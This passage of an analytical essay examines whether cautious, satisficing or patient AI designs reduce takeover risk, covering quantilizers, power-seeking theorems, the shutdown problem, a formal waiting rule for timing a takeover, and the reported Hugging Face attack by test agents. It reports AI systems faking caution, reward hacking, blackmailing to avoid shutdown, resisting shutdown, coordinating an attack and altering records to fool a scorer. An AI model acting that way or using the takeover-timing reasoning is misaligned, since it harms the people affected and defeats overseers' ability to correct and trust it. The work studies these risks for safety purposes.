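Caution may also be quick to learn. Forethought cites a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 32 examples of cautious choices in a single pass. The model then chose cautiously between gambles and described itself as risk-averse, without any examples in its prompt. If caution is this easy to train, developers could instil it before an AI acquires long-term goals that would give it a reason to resist. However, caution learned from so few examples may also be easy for later training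 to undo.

### Faked caution and unwanted traits

An AI that already wanted vast resources, and understood that it was in training, could pretend to be cautious. Pretending would be easy, because the AI could work out the expected answer from the same formula used to score it. A risk-neutral AI that takes a sure $40 over a coin toss for $100 gives up only $10 on average, which is trivial if it expects a later chance at vast resources. Using real money in training does not remove this problem unless the sums are large enough to tempt the AI.

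Forethought accepts that training would probably fail against such an AI, and hopes to make AIs cautious before they reach that stage. It admits that the order in which an AI acquires caution, long-term goals and an understanding of its situation is speculative. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about AI training before developers begin to shape their behaviour, so some of that understanding may come very early. Long-term goals might develop later, which would leave more time to instil caution.

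Developers could look for faked caution by training an AI on prizes below $1,000 and testing it on prizes of up to $100,000. This would catch an AI whose caution faded as the stakes rose, but not one that recognised the test. In an online discussion of its proposal, Forethought was unsure whether training could make superintelligent AIs reliably cautious in situations very different from their training. It was somewhat more optimistic about less capable AIs.

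Training for caution might also change an AI's character in other ways. Other researchers found that training models to write insecure computer code can make them deceptive and give them malicious views on unrelated subjects. One explanation is that a model has learned many characters from human writing, and training on insecure code makes it act more like the malicious ones. Training on cautious choices might likewise make an AI act more like characters that are easily satisfied, which could be useful. It might also bring out timid, regretful characters, which could make the AI reluctant to report bad news.

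A developer could add stories about sensible, cautious AIs to the text that a model first learns from. The developer could also tell the model to use the CARA formula in each training question. An obedient model would then already give the right answer, so training would be less likely to change its character. But a misaligned model might follow the instruction too, and learn to be cautious only when told to.

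## Would a satisficing AI stop at a modest amount of resources?

A developer could try to build an AI that seeks only a modest amount of resources and stops once it has them, instead of training one to dislike gambles. This idea comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who used the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for how people choose when they cannot compare every option. Someone selling a house, for example, cannot know every future offer but can set a price and accept the first offer that reaches it. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes the standard rule as exploring until some action beats a set aspiration level, then sticking with that action.

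Simon saw satisficing as a way to cope with limited time and knowledge. AI safety researchers adopted the idea because an AI that stopped at "good enough" might leave the rest of the world alone. But a very capable AI would have little need to limit its search for better options, so its restraint would have to come from its design.

### Ten paperclips

Researchers have used "satisficer" for several designs that behave quite differently. Suppose an AI wants ten paperclips and is 99.9% sure it has them, with a 0.1% chance that it miscounted and has only nine. A recount would catch nine in ten such mistakes, and the AI could then make the missing paperclip.

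| Design | What it looks for | Score now | Score after a recount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | The first plan with at least a 99% chance of ten paperclips | passes | passes |
| Probability maximiser | The highest possible chance of at least ten | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Capped maximiser | The highest average number, where any beyond ten count for nothing | 9.999 | 9.9999 |

The probability maximiser and the capped maximiser both gain from the recount, and would gain a little more from another. They could then guard against theft, fire or faulty cameras. Each precaution would help less than the one before, but some risk would always remain. An AI that needs only a few grams of wire could therefore find a use for almost unlimited money and computing power.

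An AI that maximises its probability of success would keep adding precautions only if it lost almost nothing by taking them. Suppose it treats each recount as a loss equal to 0.01 percentage points of its chance of success. It would do the first recount, which adds 0.09 percentage points to that chance, but not the second, which adds 0.009. A developer could therefore limit such an AI by giving it a penalty for the resources it uses. The penalty would have to cover everything done on the AI's behalf, including the work of any other AIs it launched.

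An AI that is already 99.9% sure of achieving its goal also has very little to gain from a risky power grab. If a failed grab would leave it with none of its ten paperclips and a successful one would make them perfectly safe, the probability maximiser would need the grab to have a better than 99.9% chance of success. An AI with CARA utility, which also has an upper limit, would be similarly reluctant. The danger comes from steps with almost no risk to the AI, such as quietly buying more computers, and from AIs capable enough to take over at almost no risk.

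The AI's current plan already passes, so the threshold rule allows further checking but does not require it. Leaving the paperclips in a drawer and surrounding them with an army might both pass, and the AI will choose whichever it considers first. If the first plan it thinks of is a takeover with a 99.5% chance of securing ten paperclips, it will attempt the takeover.

An upper limit on the target would rule out some of these plans. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an AI that plans so that the expected values of several measures fall inside a target set, such as 9 to 11 paperclips at a cost of $5 to $10. The AI never combines the measures into a single score to maximise. But a plan can meet the target in expectation and still be very risky, since an even chance of 20 paperclips or none also averages ten. The design therefore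 needs additional safety criteria for choosing among the plans that meet the target.

### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) gave an influential argument that satisficers might not stay satisficers. He considered an AI that aims only for a threshold level of expected utility and can rewrite its own code. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one, so the AI should expect at least as much utility if it becomes a maximiser. If finding a good enough plan is hard and rewriting itself is easy, the simplest way to reach its threshold may be to become a maximiser and let its new self do the planning. Armstrong concluded that satisficers are probably about as dangerous as maximisers unless their programming rules out such strategies.

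A reader called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips on average, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so she would average 8.5 and miss her target. She would average nine if she became a maximiser, because she would then turn down the nine and get ten.

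Sally would not need to rewrite herself if she could choose a complete plan before the toss and stick to it. Armstrong replied that a satisficer that planned this way would often behave like a maximiser anyway. In this game, however, she would do so because her target equals the highest average the game allows. With a target of 8.5, she could take the nine without rewriting herself.

The argument also assumes that the satisficer has not yet reached its threshold. Armstrong accepted in the discussion that an AI already sure enough of its ten paperclips has no reason to change. The argument further assumes that a maximiser would serve the AI's goal well. Another reader noted that a satisficer with a target for the average number of paperclips would accept a 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, because the average is ten. An ordinary paperclip maximiser would also take that gamble, but a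 capped maximiser would consider the gamble worthless, so it would not want to be replaced by an ordinary maximiser.

Armstrong set aside cases in which others punish an AI for being a maximiser, but a developer that monitors its AIs would do this. A language model also usually can't edit its own weights. It might still be able to launch another AI easily, with an open-ended instruction, and that AI could keep gathering resources long after the satisficer had met its goal.

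Armstrong's argument shows that becoming a maximiser can be an acceptable plan for a satisficer, but not that the satisficer would prefer it to other acceptable plans. Ruling the plan out is still difficult. Armstrong pointed out that if the AI were required never to let its expected utility fall back below the threshold, it could blind itself or switch itself off, because its estimate could never fall without new information.

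### Quantilizers

A satisficer's safety depends on which of the acceptable plans it picks. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a design that makes this choice more predictable. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, weighted, for example, by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q.

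This limits the expected harm, even from dangers that the developer forgot to include in the AI's utility function. Choosing from the top tenth makes each action in that tenth ten times as likely as before and rules out all the others. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so

expected harm of a quantilizer's action ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of an ordinary action

Suppose one in a million ordinary actions would cause a catastrophe. A quantilizer that uses the top 10% would have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one, and a quantilizer that uses the top 1% would have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance. A maximiser would be certain to cause a catastrophe if the action with the highest expected utility were catastrophic.

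A quantilizer is also less likely to hand its work to a maximiser. If people almost never did this, the quantilizer would rarely do it either. That protection would weaken if it became common for people to launch AI agents with open-ended goals.

The limit on harm applies to each choice separately. If a quantilizer that uses the top 1% made 10,000 independent decisions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63%, compared with 1% for someone who took ordinary actions throughout. In a five-step plan, if the quantilizer chose each step separately, a particular sequence could become up to 100^5, or ten billion, times as likely as it would be under ordinary behavior. Choosing the whole sequence at once would keep the factor at 100, but the quantilizer would then perform only as well as the best 1% of ordinary sequences.

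*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions over many steps with a discount rate, on the assumption that the costs are independent. A slow power grab might violate that assumption, since each step could be harmless alone.

The outcome also depends heavily on which actions count as ordinary. According to *When to use quantilization*, the developer may forget to penalise some failures, but not failures that are common among the people the AI learns from. An AI that learned from ruthless traders would start from a much worse distribution of actions than one that learned from librarians. If the AI could predict a person's next action almost perfectly, it would have hardly any alternatives to choose from.

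Random choice would not be enough without a sensible starting distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes a form of quantilization in which every option is equally likely at the start. If most of the options with high expected utility involved gaining control of resources, this kind of quantilizer would usually choose one of those. The *Quantilization* entry on the forum LessWrong describes quantilization as more of a theoretical tool than a design that someone could build.

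### Keeping a modest amount for a year or forever

Keeping even ten paperclips forever is an ambitious goal. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone takes them. The table shows how likely the AI is to still have them after various periods, and how low the yearly risk would have to be to raise that chance to 99.9%.

| Period | Chance of keeping them at 1% yearly risk | Yearly risk needed for a 99.9% chance |
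|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99% | 0.1% |
| 10 years | 90% | 0.01% |
| 100 years | 37% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 years | 0.004% | 0.0001% |

A long period can make even the threshold rule demanding. If the AI needs a 95% chance of keeping its paperclips, doing nothing is good enough for five years but not for six. For a century, it would have to cut the yearly risk to about 0.05%, perhaps with a strong safe. For a thousand years, it might need some control over whoever could open the safe. To keep the paperclips forever, it would have to make the yearly risk fall towards zero, because any constant risk would eventually push the chance below 95%.

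Discounting reduces this demand for security. A reader of one proposal for satisfying AIs suggested, in *We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs*, giving an AI the goal of keeping a tungsten cube on the desk of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Each year would count for about 21% less than the one before, so that half of the total value came from the first three years:

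utility = ∫ e^(−0.231t) × c(t) dt

Here c(t) is 1 while the cube is on the desk and 0 otherwise. If the AI faces a constant hazard rate h of losing the cube for good and discounts continuously at rate λ, its expected utility is λ / (λ + h) of the maximum. With λ at 23.1% and h at 1%, that share is 96%. Suppose a successful takeover would make the cube perfectly safe and a failed one would lose it at once. The AI would then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 96%.

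An AI with the same goal but a discount rate of 1% would expect only half of the greatest possible utility, so it would attempt a takeover if its chance of success were above 50%. Both AIs want one cube on one desk, but the patient one has much more to gain from controlling everything that might happen to the cube. How soon either would act depends on how its chance of success changes over time.

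### Satisfying cheap preferences

Developers may not need to design a modest goal if the AI already has one. Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (March 2026) that developers should satisfy an AI's unintended preferences when this takes few resources and the AI has not been caught doing anything dangerous. His main example is an AI that wants a high score for its work. The developer could compute a training update that rewards the AI fully, and never use the updated weights.

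Mallen compares such preferences to hunger, which is harmless in people who can buy food but may drive them to steal if they cannot. He also sees a possible benefit for work that people find hard to check. An AI that is sure of its score has less reason to cheat, so any genuine wish to help would have more influence on what it does.

To find out how much to give, the developer offers the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and, say, a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. The developer adjusts the guaranteed reward until the AI finds the two about equally good, then provides that reward on every task unless it catches the AI undermining its control. If all of the AI's unintended preferences are cheap, it should attempt a takeover only if

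chance of success > 0.99 × chance that the developer keeps its promise

An AI that was 90% confident in the promise would need more than an 89% chance of success. Forethought's payments work similarly, but Forethought would train the AI to be content with little, whereas Mallen starts from what the AI already wants.

The method fails if the AI also has a preference that takes a lot of resources to satisfy. Mallen gives the example of an AI whose preferences are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Once the easy preferences are satisfied, only the ambitious ones guide its choices, although it would still have a strong reason not to get caught. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a more general objection in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* A person can have enough oxygen and still want to improve the world without limit,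 so their preferences as a whole are insatiable. An AI with many different preferences could be the same.

But an AI that always wants more resources won't necessarily take large risks to get them. Suppose that satisfying the preferences that require few resources gives an AI 0.9 units of utility, that controlling the world would add at most 0.1, and that a failed takeover would leave it with zero. The AI would need a better than 90% chance of success to justify an attempt. If the value of control had no upper limit, a much smaller chance could be enough.

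Like any reward, satiation also fails if the AI doubts the developer's promise or is confident that it can take over. That confidence could be mistaken, and Mallen notes that lotteries with stated odds might not reveal the error.

Preferences about the distant future are especially hard to satisfy, because developers have little control over it. They are also hard to measure. A developer can vary the score it gives from one task to the next, but it cannot honestly offer permanent storage of the weights in one experiment and deletion in the next. It would have to rely on hypothetical questions or on what the AI says it wants. When Mallen tried his procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of this kind, though in one trial it chose a $50 donation to charity, which Mallen made.

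A satisfied AI might also work less hard. Mallen suggests that a little more training could fix this, but worries that the AI might then no longer be content with cheap rewards, as people get used to a higher income.

### Early experiments

A later proposal from Redwood Research, *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, would train an AI to have an easily satisfied preference, wanting only a high score on its current task. Training sometimes rewards cheating by mistake, and the hope is that these rewards would strengthen the desire for a score rather than a more dangerous motive. When the AI was in use, the developer would tell it that it would receive full marks whatever it did. This assurance would not help if the AI cheated out of habit, without thinking about its score.

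*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* (May 2026) tested this with Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. The researchers gave it programming problems in which one test was wrong, so it could pass only by cheating. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned about a fictional AI with the desired preference and saw 200 examples of that AI cheating because it wanted a score. Afterward, when told that its score was already guaranteed, it cheated on about 10% of new problems, compared with almost all of them when trained without the 200 examples.

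The examples contained the same kind of cheating that the model would later use, which developers could not always arrange in practice. There were also only ten new problems. When its score was not guaranteed, the model cheated even on simple tasks where an honest answer would have earned full marks, so it had not learned exactly the preference the researchers intended.

Even a reward with a strict upper limit can keep agents from learning their task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained small agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a simulated grid of rooms. The agents also earned up to 0.75 in total reward per attempt for relieving three needs that built up over time. When Metoyer added an action that reset the needs directly, agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

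Agents could earn more reward by reaching the goal than by giving up on the task. In every layout that Metoyer checked, an agent could reset its needs once or twice, reach the goal and earn at least 1.46, while one that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75. The agents failed to learn this and continued to act almost at random. When each reset reduced their reward by 0.1, they learned the task in every run. These agents were far simpler than language models and had no resources to seize, so the result mainly suggests that an AI with a bounded reward may not learn to do its job.

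## Would a patient AI act early or wait?

The AI that wanted a tungsten cube on a desk had more to gain from a takeover if it was patient, because control of the world would keep the cube safe for longer. But patience does not always make power more attractive, and even when it does, it may also lead an AI to delay a takeover attempt until its chances improve.

### When patience makes power more attractive

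Suppose that an AI can make 1 million paperclips a year forever if it cooperates, or 5 million a year if it controls the world. At a discount rate of r, a steady stream of paperclips has a present value equal to its yearly size divided by r. If a failed power grab would leave the AI with nothing, and p is its chance of success, it prefers the attempt if

p × (5 million / r) > 1 million / r

The discount rate cancels out, so the AI needs a chance of success above 20% whether it discounts at 1% a year or 50%. An impatient AI cares less about both decades of power and decades of steady work.

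Patience matters if the attempt uses up resources at the start. Suppose preparing for it uses up materials that would have made 10 million paperclips today, and the chance of success is 30%. The attempt then brings in an average of 1.5 million paperclips a year, 0.5 million more than cooperation. At a discount rate of 2%, the extra output is worth 25 million paperclips today, so the AI would go ahead. At 10%, it is worth only 5 million, so the AI would rather cooperate.

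A slow takeover also suits a patient AI better. If the AI earned nothing for five years before control paid off, the value of control would be multiplied by e^(−5r). Control might also protect the AI from replacement. A cooperating AI that faces replacement at a hazard rate of h values its work at only 1 million / (r + h), because replacement will eventually end that work. The table shows the chance of success the AI would need in each case.

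| Discount rate | Control pays off at once | Control pays off after five years | Control pays off at once and removes a 5% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 22% | 6% |
| 20% | 20% | 54% | 16% |
| 69% | 20% | no chance is enough | 19% |

A patient AI that feared replacement would therefore accept much worse odds than one with a secure future. The same fear would make little difference to a very impatient AI, because it hardly values the years that control would protect.

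The AI's goals must also extend far enough into the future for a takeover to help achieve them. A takeover that takes a week would not help an AI that wants only to deliver coffee within five minutes. Even an AI with long-term goals might have a lawful alternative, since it could save and invest what it earns.

### Power-seeking theorems and the discount rate

These examples start with an AI that already wants something control would provide. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* how common such goals are among all possible goals. They studied simple worlds with a finite number of states, each with its own reward. An optimal agent moves between states to earn the highest total discounted reward, and the closer its discount factor d is to 1, the more patient it is.

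Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as its ability to achieve many different goals:

power at s = ((1 − d) / d) × average of (best discounted total from s − reward at s)

The average covers a range of possible reward functions. Subtracting the reward at s leaves out the agent's current state, and the factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down permanently has a power of 1/2, because it is stuck with one random reward. An agent that can stay forever in whichever of two rooms it prefers has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

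Neither of those values depends on d. But suppose the agent can stay in one room and must leave the other after a single step. Its power is then 0.67 if it is very impatient and 0.58 if it is very patient. The impatient agent considers only its next room, while the patient one also takes into account that it can spend at most half its time in the room it must keep leaving.

Turner and colleagues prove one theorem that holds at every discount rate. If one action keeps open copies of all the options that another action would, and perhaps more, it is optimal for at least as many reward functions. They count reward functions by swapping the rewards of different states, and the theorem requires a close symmetry between the options. A more widely applicable theorem covers only agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future, which corresponds to d = 1. These agents tend to end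 up where there are more states to settle in, so they tend to avoid shutdown, which is a single state with no way out. In Pac-Man, for example, staying alive would be optimal for most reward functions, even ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

A simple case shows why patience matters. An agent can shut down or enter a corridor that leads to 1,000 rooms, and can then stay in any room it likes. Every state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1:

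| Discount factor | Chance that the corridor is the better choice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 95% |
| 1 | 99.9% |

The least patient agent compares the shutdown state only with the corridor, while the most patient agent compares it with the best of 1,000 rooms.

Impatient agents might still seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that short-sighted optimal agents might tend to gather short-term power and far-sighted ones long-term power. For instance, a short-sighted AI might take the cash from a shop's till, while a far-sighted one might buy the shop.

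Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that patient optimal agents, with d close to 1, would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, including people. They proved that power changes smoothly with d, so an action that gains more power at d = 1 also does so at values just below 1. They left open whether such actions would also usually be optimal just below 1. Their theorems assume perfect planning in a finite world that the agent can fully observe.

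### Objections to counting goals

The philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that results like these give little support to fears of a catastrophic power grab. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, showing that power is useful to an AI does not show that the AI would disempower humanity to get it.

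He also objects to treating all ways of assigning rewards alike. Someone who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her. Most ways of assigning rewards to these acts would favour something other than helping, but we can infer almost nothing from this about what a decent person will do. Developers likewise choose rewards with some care. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but think it may be hard to find ones that do not encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

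Thorstad's most original objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, in which the agent can do nothing but count sheep in different ways and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. If agents would do so, developers would have an easy way to make them safe. Supporters could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much the same. But that reply would also undermine the argument that agents avoid shutdown, because it implies that the number of states is not a good guide to an agent's choices.

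This is a strong objection to predicting an AI's behaviour by counting goals. It does not affect the calculation for an AI known to want as many paperclips as possible, since that calculation starts from a specified goal. Even if Thorstad's objections are right, patience could make some misaligned AIs more dangerous, but the objections cast doubt on claims that most patient AIs would be more dangerous.

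### Patience and the shutdown button

Turner and colleagues' results concern the share of goals for which avoiding shutdown is optimal. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) asked how much an agent would give up to influence its own shutdown. Tampering with a shutdown button takes time and resources that the agent could spend on its goal, which may deter it from tampering. Thornley proved that this deterrent is weaker for patient agents.

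His example is an agent that wants to discover facts and would rather find 101 facts in the next step than 50 in this one. Suppose someone will press the button after this step unless the agent spends the step preventing it. The agent can work normally, find 50 facts and shut down, or it can protect itself and find none now but 101 in the next step. Because it is patient enough to wait for more facts, it is also willing to give up 50 facts to delay shutdown. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would give up at most 50 facts, while one with a discount factor of 0.99 would give up to 99.

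The theorem also applies to agents that want to shut down sooner. An agent that expected its later steps to be worse than nothing would make a sacrifice now to cause the shutdown, and a more patient agent would make a larger one.

Thornley describes patience as a trade-off, because developers cannot simply make agents impatient. An agent that cared only about its next step might ignore everything more than a fraction of a second away, and would seem to act at random. But an AI patient enough to manage a factory for a year would generally give up more to influence its shutdown than one that can manage only the next hour.

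The proof assumes that the agent can rank any two futures, including those in which it lasts for different lengths of time. Thornley is exploring whether developers could train agents that have no preferences between futures of different lengths. Such an agent might work patiently within whatever time it had but give up nothing to get more.

Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents with this aim. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the agents collected coins on a small grid and could press a button to make the game longer. Training rewarded them for collecting coins efficiently in a game of any given length, but not for favouring longer games. They learned almost perfectly to collect coins efficiently without favouring longer games. Thorstad objects that such agents give up too much. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers ten, an agent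 that chooses each length half the time averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would get all ten.

Thorstad also questions how often agents would resist a shutdown request. He compares them to his dog, which wants to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing might cause a disaster, and an AI that cares about people's wishes may have a further reason to comply. Thorstad makes this point about another of Thornley's theorems, but it is also relevant to the one about patience, because an AI that expected its later work to do harm would not sacrifice anything to continue. The point is little reassurance about an AI that wants only paperclips, since it would not mind causing a disaster for people.

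A theorem by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) also depends on patience. They take a reward function that makes shutdown optimal, then swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, shutdown is no longer optimal. They then assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to perfect behaviour in the situations the agent met in training, so in some new situations, most agents would avoid shutdown. Thorstad rejects this assumption because a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

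### The waiting rule

A patient AI that wants control still has to decide when to act. Suppose its chance of success if it acts after t years is p(t), control is worth V from the moment it succeeds, and a failed attempt or replacement leaves it with nothing. Let h be its hazard rate and let r cover every other reason it has for discounting. Today, a plan to act after t years is worth

e^(−(r + h)t) × p(t) × V

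If the AI waits slightly longer, its chance of success grows at the proportional rate p′(t) / p(t), while the other part of the formula shrinks at the rate r + h. It should therefore keep waiting as long as

p′(t) / p(t) > r + h

For example, suppose the AI's chance of success will double from 10% to 20% over the next year. With a discount rate of 2% and a hazard rate of 5%, waiting a year is worth 18.6% of V, compared with 10% for acting now, so the AI waits. An AI that doesn't discount at all but has a hazard rate of 1 a year has a 63% chance of being replaced within the year. For this AI, waiting is worth only 7.4% of V, so it acts now.

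Doubling in a year is a continuous growth rate of about 69%, and a 50% yearly chance of replacement is a continuous risk of the same size. An AI facing that risk, with no other reason to discount, would therefore find the two options equally good. Since the discount rate r and the replacement risk h affect the timing in the same way, someone who saw an AI act in haste could not tell whether it was impatient or expected to be replaced.

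A chance of success cannot keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100%. Suppose it follows an S-shaped curve that also rises from 10% to 20% in the first year:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + 9e^(−0.81t))

Growth slows as the chance approaches 100%, and the AI acts once growth falls to r + h. The table shows the results for a discount rate of 2%.

| Hazard rate | How long the AI waits | Chance of success when it acts | Chance of replacement before then | Overall chance that it takes control |
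|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.6 years | 91% | 24% | 69% |
| 30% | 3.2 years | 61% | 62% | 23% |
| 50% | 2.0 years | 36% | 63% | 13% |
| 100% | acts at once | 10% | none | 10% |

Faster replacement leads the AI to act sooner and at worse odds. It also makes any one AI much less likely to take control. But a developer that replaces its models quickly has more models that might try. If five misaligned models in a row each made an attempt with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 41%, unless the developer learned from the early failures.

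An AI that earns wages while it waits has another reason for delay. If the wages are worth w a year to it, the rule becomes

p′(t) / p(t) + w / (p(t) × V) > r + h

With growth of 69% and a hazard rate of 1, the AI with a 10% chance of success would wait if its wages were worth slightly more than 3% of V a year. A modest payment for cooperation could be worth that much to an AI that is very averse to risk over resources. Without wages, risk attitude does not affect the timing, because every plan ends with either control or nothing.

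If an AI would rather make an attempt than cooperate and its chances of success are falling, the rule favours acting at once, even if the AI is perfectly patient. A model's abilities are largely fixed when its training ends, but its chances might still improve if people gave it more access to their systems. Its chances might fall if developers tightened security or used stronger models to monitor it.

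### Concealment or early action

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a misaligned AI would behave well while it was weak and strike without warning once it was strong enough to win. He called this a treacherous turn. If he is right, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of good goals.

The waiting rule supports this argument when an AI expects its chances to grow quickly and its goals to survive in the meantime. Good behaviour could help with both, because developers are less likely to retrain an AI that seems well behaved and more likely to trust it with important work. But researchers might discover the AI's concealed goals by examining its internal workings, and the AI would have to include that risk in its hazard rate.

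The argument is weaker for models in service for only a year or two. A model that expected its successor to have different goals might see the present as its best chance, even if that chance was poor. A developer would then be more likely to see clumsy attempts by early models than a single successful attempt by a later one.

Whether the prospect of replacement pushes an AI to act early depends on what the AI wants to preserve. An AI that cared only about its goal, and expected most replacements to share it, could wait for years or leave the attempt to a more capable successor. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that expects its programmers to build another with similar goals. It might even malfunction on purpose, in a reassuring way, so that the programmers would trust the next system more.

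A known replacement date has a different effect from a constant risk of replacement. Suppose a model is certain to stay in service for exactly a year, and its chance of success will double in that time. A patient model should wait until just before the year ends to act. Announcing retirement dates might therefore make most of a model's working life safer but its last few weeks more dangerous.

Experiments offer some evidence on how current models respond to imminent shutdown. Thorstad describes a test in which Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The threat looks like early action by an AI with little time left.

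Other results point to a simpler motive. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and carried on in 88 to 95% of trials. But the resistance disappeared when researchers at Google DeepMind either told three leading models exactly how to comply or explained that a more capable system would replace them.

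An AI that wanted to protect its own long-term goals would probably have resisted more strongly when it learned it was about to be replaced. These models seem to have resisted mainly because they had been told to finish the problems. However, an AI with hidden goals might also have complied if it suspected a test or thought resistance was hopeless.

### Goals on a cosmic scale

An AI that cared equally about all future times could wait much longer than any developer's planning horizon with little relative loss. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated how much value a civilisation loses by delaying the settlement of space. On his cautious estimate, each second of delay loses about 100 trillion potential human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so this loss is a tiny share of the total. Bostrom calculated that, for someone who wants to maximise the total, reducing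 the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

Bostrom's arithmetic about what utilitarians should do also applies to an AI whose goal is to turn galaxies into paperclips. On his figures, a year's delay would reduce the number of paperclips it could make by no more than about a billionth. If waiting carried no other risk, the AI should wait a year for even a tiny improvement in its chance of success.

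In practice, when this AI acted would depend largely on the hazard rate, which is the yearly risk that it would lose its chance to act. Developers might replace it, or a rival AI might take control first. A hazard rate of one in a million would matter a thousand times as much as the delay itself. An AI with vast ambitions and perfect patience could therefore still have reason to act early.

Even a low discount rate removes most of an AI's motive to wait for distant galaxies. At 2% a year, a benefit a thousand years away is worth about two billionths of the same benefit today, and 86% of the value of a steady stream comes from its first century. The volume of space an AI could reach grows roughly with the cube of time, which is far too slow to make up for exponential discounting. An AI with this discount rate might still want to control the Earth, but the distant universe would add almost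 nothing to the value of doing so.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had shared a message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

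Their motive seems to have been tied to the task. Many agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer into giving them a pass. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their actions because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers.

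The attack shows that AI agents can coordinate for several days and try to hide what they are doing. A misaligned AI with longer-term goals would need both abilities. But the attack does not show that the agents were gathering power for later use, because an agent that wants to pass a test has no reason to wait once the test is running. Success afterwards is worth nothing to it.

The agents' goals also seem to have reached beyond their own runs. The agent that started the message board passed its research to a newer agent with the same task, which then organised hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by joining experiments to gain information for the group. How long a single instance runs is therefore a poor guide to how long a group of agents can pursue a project. But the project was still to beat the scorer, and helping other agents pass the same test is very different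 from planning to control resources for decades.

The attack fits a wider pattern. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), published before the attack, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to finish the work or appear to. METR knew of no cases outside artificial scenarios of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year.

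This record is some evidence against the idea that many current models have long-term goals of their own. If they did and expected replacement to end those goals, at least a few might have tried early to gain lasting power. But they might also have judged their chances too poor to try, or expected later models to share their goals.

The record is much weaker evidence about patient AIs that expect their chances to improve. If one model in ten had a hidden long-term goal and was waiting for a better opportunity, those models would have behaved well so far, and the list of known incidents could look the same. Impatient agents are more likely to act while developers can still catch them, so they will be overrepresented in any such list. In the essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last.

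Investigators could learn more by asking what the agents would have done in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists this among the questions METR wants such inquiries to answer, along with whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If training had rewarded agents for tricking scorers, a desire for a high score would explain most of what happened. That explanation would be less convincing if an agent had also tried to copy its weights to an outside server, where they would survive after the test.

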